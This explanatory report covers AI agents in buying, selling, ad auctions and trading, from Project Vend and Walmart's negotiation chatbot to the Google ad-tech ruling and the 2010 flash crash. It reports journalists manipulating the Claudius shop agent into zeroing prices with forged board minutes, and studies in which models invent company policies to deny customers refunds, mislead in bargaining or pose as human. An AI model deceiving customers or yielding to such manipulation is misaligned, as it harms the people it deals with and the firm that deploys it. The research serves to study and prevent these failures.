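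Anthropic considers the new research procedure one of the most useful changes and suspects that the manager may have made things worse. The experiment can't confirm either view because Anthropic made many changes over the same months, had no unchanged shop for comparison, and noticed that its employees were growing tired of asking for deals.

Checking the price of a deal isn't enough, because a reasonably priced deal can still be illegal. In one case, an employee asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. The price was reasonable, but US law has banned onion futures since 1958. The agents dropped the plan only after another employee told them about the ban.

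Anthropic then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* attack the system. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), nearly 70 journalists took part and twice persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero, first by appealing to its "communist roots" and later with forged board minutes that suspended its AI manager's authority. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave both away, and ended more than $1,000 in the red.

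In the later design described in Anthropic's *Commerce agent*, a person must approve price changes outside the conversation. An approval typed into the chat has no effect, so forged minutes would have been useless. These are a vendor's recommendations, and Anthropic hasn't published failure rates for shops that follow them.

### Negotiating with thousands of small suppliers

Firms have made more progress with agents that buy, especially from suppliers too small to justify a buyer's time. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, 80% of a company's spending typically goes to 20% of its suppliers. The rest usually get a standard contract that they can't negotiate. Walmart now uses software from Pactum for these contracts, with thousands of suppliers according to Liang and Xu.

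Before a negotiation, Walmart's staff decide which trade-offs they would accept. They might pay a supplier earlier for a lower price, or exchange the right to end the contract at will for a 60-day notice period. The chatbot presents the options to a person at the supplier, who can make a counteroffer. The systems that MIT Sloan Management Review described in 2023 were deterministic, so they couldn't invent a concession the way Claudius did.

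*How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) reported that Walmart's chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the 89 suppliers in its first pilot, with average savings of 1.5%. If that average covers only the suppliers that agreed, Walmart saved about 1% across all 89. By 2023, Walmart had extended the chatbot to larger suppliers and more countries, and MIT Sloan Management Review put the average savings at 7% to 10%. In surveys, 83% of suppliers liked being able to make a counteroffer, and 67% found the system easy to use.

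Walmart International has automated negotiations for over $7 billion of spending, and the shipping company Maersk for $1 billion, but both totals include electronic auctions, in which suppliers bid against each other, as well as chatbot negotiations. The MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* describes Walmart's AI as agreeing to replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, whereas an expert at Maersk approves the final agreement.

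None of these savings were measured against similar suppliers that didn't negotiate with the chatbot. Many small suppliers had never had a chance to negotiate, so a short email offering the same trade-offs might have saved almost as much. Staff could opt out of automation or choose the deals best suited to it, which makes the results look better than they would across all contracts. A supplier that accepts a lower price may recover the money through slower deliveries or a higher price next year. A case study from the Thunderbird School of Global Management found efficiency gains at Walmart and Maersk but also difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships.

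To test whether a negotiating chatbot saves money, a firm could divide 400 suppliers at random into two equal groups. One group would negotiate with the chatbot, and the other would receive an email instead. After a year, the firm would compare the total cost of buying from each group, including the cost of late deliveries and of suppliers that refused to deal. The published accounts of the Walmart and Maersk programmes don't describe such an experiment.

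Simulations can't replace that trial, but they suggest that language models pay more than they need to when they buy. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models bargained with simulated suppliers. On a scale where accepting the first quote scores 0.50, the models scored between 0.60 and 0.81, and none brought a supplier down to its cost. The choice of model mattered about four times as much as the supplier's bargaining style. All but 73 of the 12,060 negotiations with honest suppliers ended in a deal, so agreement rates hardly differed between models.

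### Whether a sales agent may bluff

The chair seller's floor is $80. Its agent can say "I can offer $85" without lying, but it is bluffing if it says "$85 is the lowest we can go". Courts rarely punish such bluffs between businesses, and the American Bar Association's model ethics rules don't ordinarily treat a negotiator's statement about an acceptable settlement as a statement of fact. Bluffing consumers is riskier because false claims about a price can break consumer law.

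Inventing a rival buyer is much riskier. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had lied about having another offer in order to get a higher rent. False urgency can be illegal too. EU law forbids traders from trying to rush consumers by falsely telling them that an offer is about to end. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive sales practices in general.

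Language models mislead when they bargain, even without special training. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models negotiate over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some negotiations, one agent knew both sides' reservation prices and the other knew only its own. A separate model rated the better-informed agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the score for misleading but technically true statements. In one case, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 for a kilogram of rice called $1.95 a fair price.

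Lying to customers about what the firm owes them is worse than hiding a price limit. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested for such lies in 112 customer-service cases, including refunds, security deposits and insurance claims. In 64 of them, the customer was entitled to what they asked for. Each model first answered a neutral question about what the customer was owed. It then received a business goal, such as keeping costs down, that didn't mention lying, and dealt with a simulated customer. The researchers counted a denial as deceptive only if the model had answered the neutral question correctly.

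Some of the 18 models rarely lied under this pressure, while others lied in several kinds of cases. The lies were often invented company policies, such as a rule that customers couldn't return opened packages. When the researchers told the models to deny the claim and give a false explanation, most lied much more. *DecepEval* (2026) also found that pressure and incentives made all kinds of models more deceptive in professional tasks, even usually honest ones. A firm can repeat the customer test on its own agent by asking it what a customer is owed and then checking what it tells that customer.

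Training an agent to sell can make it less honest. This happened when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to maximise its own profit, though the model also got better deals. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a model trained to win buyers wrote that a product was made of silicone, although the description it was given didn't mention silicone. In the customer-service experiment, rewarding models for serving the business didn't raise the rate of lying by more than chance would explain, while training for honesty reduced it.

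Honesty may also reduce sales. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) found that a more honest sales agent sold less in simulated conversations about a product with known flaws. The researchers achieved a better balance between honesty and sales by adjusting the model's internal activity than by rewriting its instructions. But their measure of sales left out returns, complaints and lawsuits, which a firm would need to count before concluding that dishonesty was profitable.

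### Telling people that they are dealing with software

Firms have a commercial reason to hide that an agent is software. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a chatbot or a person. The chatbot sold as well as skilled staff when customers didn't know it was a chatbot, but telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80%. The effect might be smaller now that far more people use AI.

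Hiding that an agent is an AI is often illegal. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule also covers a supplier's sales representative who negotiates with a buyer's chatbot, but it doesn't apply when two programs deal only with each other. California prohibits using a bot to deceive people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. Maine requires businesses to give clear notice that a chatbot isn't human if it might lead a reasonable consumer to believe it is.

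A firm can break these rules by accident, because agents sometimes pose as people without anyone asking them to. During the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. An agent in Project Deal claimed to have moved house, and Anthropic suspected that it was playing the part of a human online. Firms should therefore build the notice into the chat window or the opening of the call, so that it doesn't depend on what the model says.

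### Charging each customer a different price

A sales agent can learn a lot about what a customer would pay if she mentions her budget, says she needs an order by Friday, or accepts the first offer without hesitation. The firm can combine this information with her location and past purchases. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that pricing tools could also use shoppers' mouse movements on a page.

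Suppose three customers would pay up to $120, $100 and $85 for the chair that costs the firm $70.

| Pricing rule | Prices paid | Firm's profit | Customers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price of $100 | $100, $100, no sale | $60 | $20 |
| Each customer pays their limit | $120, $100, $85 | $95 | $0 |
| Personal discounts, but never more than $100 | $100, $100, $85 | $75 | $20 |

The best argument for personalised prices is that the third customer gets a chair only because the firm can charge her less. Her purchase raises the total gain from $80 to $95. But if the firm charges everyone their limit, it takes the extra $15 and the $20 that the first customer used to keep. If the agent can only offer discounts from a public price, the first customer keeps that $20, as long as the firm doesn't respond by raising the public price to $120.

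Competition can protect customers too, since a rival could offer the first customer $110. This helps least when a customer is in a hurry or doesn't know where else to look, and she may be willing to pay more for those reasons rather than because she is rich. The agent can also guess wrong, or rely on details that correlate with race, such as a postcode.

Language models don't yet seem good at using knowledge of the other side's limit in a negotiation. When the seller's agent in the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues knew the buyer's limit but the buyer didn't know the seller's, the buyer got 58% to 70% of the gain, the opposite of what game theory predicts. The uninformed agents usually opened with extreme offers, while the informed ones opened more modestly and conceded more. A firm shouldn't count on this weakness to protect its customers, because ordinary pricing software can calculate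 a personal price for the model to present.

Neither the EU nor the United States bans personalised prices in general. EU traders must tell consumers before an online purchase if they used automated decision-making to personalise the price, though they don't have to explain how. EU data protection law also restricts the use of personal data and fully automated decisions with significant effects.

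Since November 2025, New York has generally required firms that set a consumer's price with an algorithm using her personal data to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" in capital letters. A firm may well need to display this notice if its agent remembers a customer's budget from an earlier conversation and bases a quote on it.

The federal Robinson-Patman Act can make it illegal to charge competing businesses different prices for the same goods if the difference harms competition, unless the seller has a defence such as lower delivery costs. A published discount for orders of 50 chairs or more is safer under all these rules if every customer can get it and the price doesn't depend on who is asking.

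## Handing bids to software in advertising auctions

A sales agent can wait for a pricing program or a manager to approve its quote, but an advertiser can't wait for approval of each bid because ad space is auctioned while the page loads. When someone opens a news article, the publisher's ad server, the program that manages its advertising space, offers the slot beside the text to one or more exchanges. Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC* describes these exchanges as marketplaces that can collect and rank bids from many buying tools almost instantly.

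An ad slot's value depends on who sees it. If a hotel earns $100 from a booking and 2% of readers like this one would book after seeing its ad, showing the ad to this reader is worth $2. If only 0.1% would book, it is worth 10 cents. (These figures are illustrative, and real slots are usually worth far less than $2.) Nobody at the hotel could predict how likely each reader is to book, so an autobidder makes the prediction and sets the bid.

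The hotel states only a goal and its limits. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) describes the main options. An advertiser can ask for as many clicks as possible within a daily budget, or as many sales as possible at a stated average cost or return. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) calls autobidding the prevalent way to manage campaigns.

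### First-price and second-price rules

The highest bidder pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Suppose a slot is worth $2 to the hotel and the best rival bid is $1.

Under the second-price rule, the hotel can bid $2 and pay $1. Bidding $1.50 wouldn't lower the price, and the hotel would lose the slot if the rival bid $1.60. Any extra slots it won by bidding above $2 would cost more than they are worth. Economists call an auction truthful if a bidder does best by bidding its true value, as the hotel does here.

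Under the first-price rule, a bid of $2 wins the slot but leaves the hotel no gain. The hotel should bid just over $1, which means guessing what its rivals will bid. Many platforms use this rule anyway. Google adopted it for its ad exchange in 2019, and Twitter did so for mobile apps in 2020.

### Making a budget last

Suppose the hotel has a budget of $1.50 for three slots. Each slot is worth $2 to the hotel, and their prices in a second-price auction will be $0.50, $1.00 and $1.50. If its autobidder bids the full $2 and the most expensive slot comes up first, it spends the whole budget on that slot. If it multiplies each value by 0.6, it bids $1.20 and wins the two cheaper slots for a total of $1.50, so the hotel gets $4 of value instead of $2. Adjusting bids like this is called budget pacing.

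The usual formula, for an advertiser that wants the largest gain after costs, is:

bid = value / (1 + a)

Here, *a* is the extra return the program requires on each dollar spent because the budget is limited. A multiplier of 0.6 corresponds to an *a* of about 0.67. Any multiplier between 0.5 and 0.75 would win the same two slots.

The program doesn't know future prices, so it has to find *a* as it goes. After each auction, it compares its payment with the average budget per auction:

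new a = old a + step × (payment − average budget), but never below 0

A budget of $5,000 for 10,000 auctions averages $0.50 per auction, and a suitable step size is about 0.01. If the program pays $1.50 for a slot, *a* rises by 0.01, and its next bid on a $2 slot falls from $1.20 to about $1.19. If it wins nothing, *a* falls by 0.005 and its bids rise slightly.

Aggarwal and colleagues report a guarantee that this method's total loss, compared with a bidder that knew every price in advance, grows only with the square root of the number of auctions. With 100 times as many auctions, the loss is about ten times as large. The guarantee assumes that values and prices keep coming from the same distribution. It is much weaker if they can change arbitrarily, as when a rival starts a large campaign at noon. With $2 slots and an average budget of $0.50, the method might then achieve only a quarter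 of the best possible gain.

Pacing with a single multiplier also depends on the auction rule. In a first-price auction, the hotel's $1.20 bid would win the cheapest slot but cost the full $1.20, leaving 30 cents, which is not enough for a second slot. In 2019, Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved in *Autobidding with Constraints* that their general bidding formula is optimal if and only if the auction is truthful.

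### Buying to a target return

Many advertisers set a target return, with or without a budget. Suppose the hotel asks the autobidder for as much value as possible, provided it gets at least $1 of value on average for each dollar spent. The three slots in the example are worth $6 and cost $3. A fourth slot, also worth $2, costs $3. All four together give the hotel $8 of value for $6, which meets the target, so the autobidder buys the fourth slot even though this reduces the hotel's gain after costs from $3 to $2.

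The autobidder has followed its instructions to maximise value rather than profit. It can overpay for some slots because cheap ones keep the average cost down. A target of $1.50 per dollar would have ruled out the fourth slot, but an average target can always allow some expensive purchases.

An advertiser can find unprofitable sales by changing its target cost per sale and checking what the additional sales cost. If a hotel gets 100 bookings at an average cost of $30, then raises its target to $40 and gets 110 at that average cost, its spending rises from $3,000 to $4,400. The ten extra bookings cost $140 each. If a booking earns the hotel $100, the extra bookings lose money, even though the average cost is still well below $100.

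### How much value autobidding can waste

Overpaying also takes slots away from advertisers who value them more. Suppose an exchange sells one slot in a travel article and one in a food article. The travel slot is worth $10 to the hotel and nothing to a restaurant. The food slot is worth $1 to the hotel and $10 to the restaurant. Total value is highest, at $20, when the hotel gets the travel slot and the restaurant gets the food slot.

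Both advertisers tell their autobidders to maximise value without spending more than that value in total. In a second-price auction, the hotel gets the travel slot for nothing, since nobody else wants it. It can therefore spend $10 elsewhere and still meet its target. Its autobidder multiplies all its values by 11, bids $11 for the food slot and wins it at the restaurant's bid of $10. The hotel has now spent $10 and received $11 of value. The restaurant can't outbid the hotel, because it would have to pay $11 for a slot worth $10. This is an equilibrium, and the total value is $11 instead of $20.

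If the food slot were worth almost nothing to the hotel, the total would approach half of the best possible. It can't fall any lower. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) credits this result to the 2019 work by Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, among others, and gives its conditions:

- The auctions are truthful.
- Each autobidder scales its values by a multiplier, and the multipliers are in equilibrium.
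- The total counts each advertiser's value only up to what its budget and target would let it pay.

Finding such an equilibrium is computationally hard even in second-price auctions where advertisers have only budgets, so real autobidders may never settle into one.

Changing the payment rule doesn't help much. According to *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding*, no auction without randomness can guarantee more than half of the highest possible total value to advertisers, and a first-price auction guarantees exactly half. A randomised auction for two bidders guarantees about 56%.

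The auctioneer can do better if it knows something about what slots are worth to each advertiser. *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (2021) analyses auctions that use this information to add a boost to each bid. If the boost equals the advertiser's value, the restaurant's $10 bid counts as $20. The hotel, with a boost of $1, would have to pay $19 for the food slot, which would break its target, so the restaurant gets the slot. Boosts of this size guarantee two-thirds of the best total, and boosts eight times as large guarantee 90%. These guarantees require good information about values, but not an equilibrium. When the advertisers have only return targets, the autobidders just have to meet those targets and avoid plainly inferior strategies for the guarantees to hold.

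Other conditions can affect the guarantee by more than the difference between half and two-thirds. Banchio, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2025) studied slots whose value to one advertiser depends partly on what others know, as when a rival has better data on whether a reader is a real person. Standard auctions can then waste nearly all the value, though a redesigned second-price auction restores the guarantee of half. In *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024), advertisers choose strategically which budgets to declare. The guarantee is still half if they choose without randomising, but a quarter if they randomise or are unsure about one another. If they can state only a value per click or a return target, the guarantee can shrink in proportion to the number of advertisers. A platform that wants efficient auctions should therefore let advertisers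 set a budget.

### When it pays to mislead one's own agent

In a second-price auction, a person who bids directly should bid her true value. If bidders instead use agents that learn from experience, telling her agent her true value may not be her best strategy.

Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan studied agents that minimise regret, meaning that over many rounds they do about as well as the best fixed bid would have. According to the summary of their results in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), users in repeated second-price auctions gain by misreporting their values to such agents, but in repeated first-price auctions they prefer to be honest.

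Suppose the same kind of ad slot comes up thousands of times and is worth $10 to the hotel and $8 to the restaurant. If both report these values honestly in a second-price auction, the hotel's agent soon wins nearly every time.

Now the restaurant tells its agent that the slot is worth $20. The agent learns to bid above $10 and wins nearly every time. The hotel's agent loses whether it bids $3 or $9, so it doesn't learn to prefer $9, and its bids stay scattered below $10. If they average $6, the restaurant pays $6 on average for a slot worth $8 to it. The lie is profitable only because the hotel's agent has stopped learning. If that agent had bid $10 every time, the restaurant would have lost $2 on each slot.

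In a first-price auction, the winner's agent has a reason to lower its bid until it only just wins, and the loser's agent to raise its bid whenever that would win at a profit. The price therefore ends up near the lower of the two reported values, and neither advertiser gains by lying about its value. If both are honest, the hotel pays about $8. If the restaurant claims $20, its agent has to bid about $10 to keep winning, and the restaurant loses $2 each time. If the hotel claims only $9, it still pays about $8, and if it claims $7, it loses the slot.

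These results come from simple repeated auctions. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* shows that advertisers with a budget or a target cost can sometimes gain by misreporting it under either rule. They can't gain this way in first-price auctions if every autobidder has to use a single multiplier for all its bids, but using a single multiplier is a poor way to bid in first-price auctions.

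An advertiser would need to know a lot about its rivals to exploit this deliberately, but software could find such lies by trial and error. A language model is too slow to price each slot as a page loads, so one that manages a firm's advertising would probably set the autobidder's values and targets instead. If its only instruction were to increase profit, it might learn to misreport them.

### Whether the auctioneer kept its promise

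A second-price auction also relies on the seller's honesty. If the hotel bids $10 and the next bid is $6, the hotel should pay $6. But the exchange could charge $9.50 and claim that somebody had bid that much. The hotel sees only its own bid and the bill, so it can't tell whether the claim is true. In a first-price auction, the hotel knows the correct price because it pays what it bid.

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call an auction credible if the auctioneer has no incentive to break the rules in ways that no single bidder could detect. They studied revenue-maximising auctions in which only winners pay and bidders' private values are independent draws from the same distribution. Each of the three standard formats lacks one useful property.

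| Format | Over in one step | Bidders do best by being truthful | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. A seller who invents a rival bidder to push the price above $6 risks the hotel dropping out and the slot going unsold. With the right minimum price, that risk outweighs the possible gain. But Acquisition Talk's *An auction trilemma?* (2019) points out that some advertising auctions must finish within milliseconds, which leaves no time for several rounds. Exchanges running these auctions have to choose between a rule that makes bidding simple and one that bidders can check.

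Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* that even the best first-price auction is no longer credible if the seller has private information about its own costs. A publisher may have such information if it alone knows what else it could do with the ad slot.

An advertiser that bids thousands of times can catch some cheating that it couldn't detect in a single auction. It could bid $2 on a randomly chosen half of a set of similar slots and $3 on the other half. If many of the prices it pays fall just below $2 in the first group and just below $3 in the second, the exchange is probably basing prices on the advertiser's bids. To run this test, the advertiser needs an autobidder that the exchange doesn't control.

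### One firm on both sides of the auction

Google has long run the main tools on both sides of this market. Its ad server (DFP) manages publishers' ad slots, its exchange (AdX) auctions them, and Google Ads (called AdWords in the court documents) bids on advertisers' behalf. A firm in this position could favour its own bidders in the auction, or steer them to its own exchange. It also earns more when an autobidder spends up to an advertiser's target, so it has little reason to tell the advertiser that the last ten bookings cost $140 each.

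The US government and a group of states sued Google in 2023. On April 17, 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' ad servers and ad exchanges on the open web, and had unlawfully tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX. A third claim, about networks for advertisers, failed, according to Digiday's *Judge rules against Google in ad tech antitrust case*. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals* (2026), AdX kept 20% of each sale for over a decade, and the ruling cited an estimate that Google's server handled 91% of open-web ads worldwide in 2022.

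Demand from AdWords advertisers was an important part of Google's power. According to a passage of the ruling that the Department of Justice quoted, Google employees understood that limiting access to this demand compelled publishers to use AdX and DFP. Choosing where an agent places its bids can therefore shut out a rival exchange, even if every auction follows its published rules.

Google's exchange also had a "last look", a chance to outbid other exchanges after they had made their offers. If a rival exchange offered $4 for a slot, Google could take it for slightly more if the slot was attractive, or pass. AdExchanger's *Thanks to the DOJ we now know what Google really thought* reports that Google gave this up in 2019, when it moved to first-price auctions partly because most other exchanges already had.

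On September 2, 2026, Brinkema ordered Google to change its conduct worldwide for six years, but refused to make it sell AdX or publish the code of DFP's final auction. According to the Department of Justice (2026), AdX must send real-time bids to rival ad servers, and both AdX and DFP must work with Prebid, open-source software that lets exchanges compete for a slot. Google also agreed to "disclose how its black-box advertising auctions work" and not to let AdWords discriminate in its bidding.

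Montoya (2026) writes in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that Google won't be able to route AdWords bids to its own exchange and server unless advertisers instruct it to in order to meet their return goals. This exception could be large, since many advertisers who use autobidders state a return goal. Someone will have to check whether Google's exchange gave those advertisers the best return. Montoya expects enforcement to be decisive and criticises the judge for rejecting nearly all the proposed protections against retaliation.

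On October 2, the two sides filed a draft judgment with their competing wordings in brackets. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*, reports that they disagree about deadlines, access to data and the powers of the court's monitor, and that publishers outside the US could wait up to 24 months under Google's version. Brinkema hadn't signed the judgment by October 6, and no outlet appears to have reported that she has since. The Justice Department hasn't ruled out an appeal. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, notes that the European Commission has taken the view that only a sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem.

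The draft covers only display ads on the open web, not search ads, social media, mobile apps or streaming. It therefore gives no protection to a hotel that lets Google's autobidder buy search ads in Google's own auction.

### Auctions inside an assistant's answer

An assistant's answer has no space for ads beside the text unless the provider creates it. Researchers have proposed several ways to sell ad placements within the answer itself.

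The simplest way to put ads in a language model's answer is to write the answer first and then insert ads at suitable points. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), advertisers bid for genres of conversation, such as travel, and the platform estimates how well each ad would fit at each point. Because the bids are for genres, the platform doesn't have to show advertisers what the user wrote. However, the number of ads is fixed in advance, so a user could get an irrelevant one when nothing fits.

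A more intrusive method influences the words as the model writes them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to each possible next token. *AdSteer* (2026) ranks competing ads by multiplying the bid, a weight for the type of keyword, and the probability that the model would have started the keyword at that point without advertising.

Suppose two hotels have equal weights. The Grand bids $5, but the model would name it at this point only 2% of the time, so its score is 0.10. The Plaza bids $2 and has a probability of 10%, so its score is 0.20 and it wins. The Plaza pays only if its full name appears in the answer. Ignoring a small minimum charge and a scaling factor, the price is the Grand's score divided by the Plaza's probability, or $1. A bid of $1 would have tied the Plaza with the Grand.

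Without a runner-up, the Plaza would pay its full $2, more than it would pay if it had a competitor. It would therefore want to bid less whenever it expects to be the only bidder. The Plaza also can't check its bill, because only the platform knows the model's probabilities and the Grand's score. A dishonest platform could charge it anything up to its bid.

The Plaza is also paying for some mentions it would have received for free. If advertising raises its chance of appearing from 10% to 40%, one in four of the mentions it pays for would have happened anyway. At $1 per mention, each additional mention therefore costs $1.33. An advertiser could measure this only if the platform left the ads out of a random sample of answers and reported how often the advertiser's name still appeared.

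Another approach gives the bids to the language model and lets it write an answer that includes the ads. *LLM-Auction* (2025) found that a small model, Qwen3-4B, did this badly without special training. It put an ad for a sofa into an answer about nourishing soups. When the advertiser of one health product bid 41 and the advertiser of another bid 1, the model didn't favour the higher bidder. When the second advertiser raised its bid to 100, the model gave both products similar prominence. After training, the model chose ads that fitted the questions better, such as one for non-slip shoes in an answer about wetland hikes.

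That training teaches a model to respond to money, which conflicts with the duty of loyalty that Wagman proposes for shopping assistants. Unless the provider marks the words an advertiser paid to influence, a user who asks for a hotel can't pick them out and ignore them the way a reader can ignore a banner beside an article.

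## Limiting the damage automated trading can do to a market

An autobidder that overpays mostly hurts its own advertiser, but a trading program that sells too much also hurts everyone else who owns the asset by lowering its price. Other programs may respond by selling too.

### Orders as commitments

Buy and sell orders bind both sides as soon as they match. If a program offers 100 shares at the best available price and a buyer is waiting at $99.90, the program has sold them before anyone can object.

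An order to buy at $99 when the price is $100 rests on the exchange's list of unfilled orders, where any seller can accept it until its owner cancels it. Traders called market makers earn their living from resting orders. One might offer to buy at $99.95 and sell at $100.05 all day, keeping the 10-cent difference. The orders waiting near the current price make up the market's depth. The more there are, the less each sale moves the price, but their owners can cancel them instantly.

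A stop order is a conditional commitment to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. An investor who bought shares at $100 each might set a stop at $95, hoping to lose no more than $5 a share. But the stop only triggers the sale and doesn't guarantee the price, so if the buyers have gone, her shares may sell for $80. She could add a minimum price of $94, but then the shares might not sell, and she might still own them when the price reaches $80.

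Suppose ten programs have stops at $99, $98 and so on down to $90, and each sale lowers the price by $1. When the price slips from $100 to $99, the first program sells. That lowers the price to $98, so the second sells, and so on until the tenth sells at $90 and the price falls to $89. In a market twice as deep, each sale would lower the price by 50 cents. The first sale would lower it to $98.50, above the next stop, so the selling would end there.

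| Where the stops are | Fall per sale | Programs that sell | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at each dollar from $99 to $90 | $1.00 | 10 | $89.00 |
| One at each dollar from $99 to $90 | $0.50 | 1 | $98.50 |
| Two at each dollar from $99 to $95 | $0.50 | 10 | $94.00 |
| All ten at $99 | $0.50 | 10 | $94.00 |

A cascade continues as long as each round of selling pushes the price down to the next stop. Deep markets and widely spaced stops prevent this, while programs that trade in similar ways make it more likely. If market makers cancel half their orders after the first sale, the harmless case in the second row can turn into something like the first.

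Every program in the example does what its owner wanted, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. Any rule that triggers selling after a price fall has the same effect as a stop order, including the one that automatically closed loans and so started the trades in *Quoine v B2C2*.

### The crash of May 6, 2010

US share prices were already falling on May 6, 2010, amid worries about Greece's debts. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), testified that the Dow Jones index was down about 1.5% by 2:00 p.m. At 2:32 an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index. Chilton (2010), a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), said in the statement *Crash Cart* that they were worth over $4 billion.

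According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Its target would be 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 changed hands, and 9,000 after a minute in which 100,000 did.

But high volume doesn't always mean there are many buyers. The final staff report, on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page, found that high-frequency traders were passing contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The program responded to the extra volume by selling faster.

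The E-mini fell 5% in four and a half minutes, and SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, fell 6%. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that resting orders to buy SPY had dropped to a quarter of their morning level. At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. IFM (2011) explains that this safeguard acts when waiting stop orders would otherwise drive the price outside a set range. Traders can still place and cancel orders during the pause. Buyers returned, and E-mini prices stabilised.

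Many individual shares kept falling. Some traded close to zero, according to minutes from the SEC and CFTC (2010), possibly because the only remaining bids were "stub quotes", which market makers had placed at absurdly low prices and never expected to be filled. The Dow had lost nearly 1,000 points before it recovered.

That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below the 2:40 p.m. price. Anyone who had sold a $100 share for $39 got it back, but a sale at $45 stood. Almost 70% of the trades between 2:40 and 3:00 were below the 2:40 price, and nearly all of them stood.

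Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit". The firm's program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, while all investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 80,000. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel, which made the market look full of sellers. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

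### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. In July 2012 it was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched the old code on.

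On August 1, 212 small customer orders activated the old code. The code had originally stopped trading once an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted shares and never retested the rest, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

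Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts. During the trading, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too. No automatic control stopped the orders, so staff had to find the problem while the system was still trading. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

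The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in six stocks that were made at prices at least 30% away from the opening price, and Knight Capital had to keep the rest. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### Limits and kill switches inside a firm

That rule, 15c3-5, requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. In the European Union, firms must test trading algorithms before using them, check orders before sending them and monitor trading in real time (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agent Observability in Finance*).

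A working limit could have greatly reduced Knight's losses. The account that collected its unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to the system that sent orders. At that morning's average rate, the account's position passed $2 million in about a second. Ordinary code has to enforce a trading limit, just as it has to enforce an assistant's spending limit.

Such limits can block large orders that a customer wants and miss some harmful ones. The seller in 2010 meant to sell all 75,000 contracts, so a size limit might have let the order through. A rule that slowed the sales when the price fell would have been more useful. A firm's own limits also can't prevent ten firms from selling at once.

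A kill switch cancels all of a firm's resting orders and blocks new ones. EU rules require trading firms to have one. How quickly it stops trading depends on how quickly a person or program decides to use it, and Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Using the switch also leaves the firm stuck with whatever it already holds, and if the firm is a market maker, the market loses depth.

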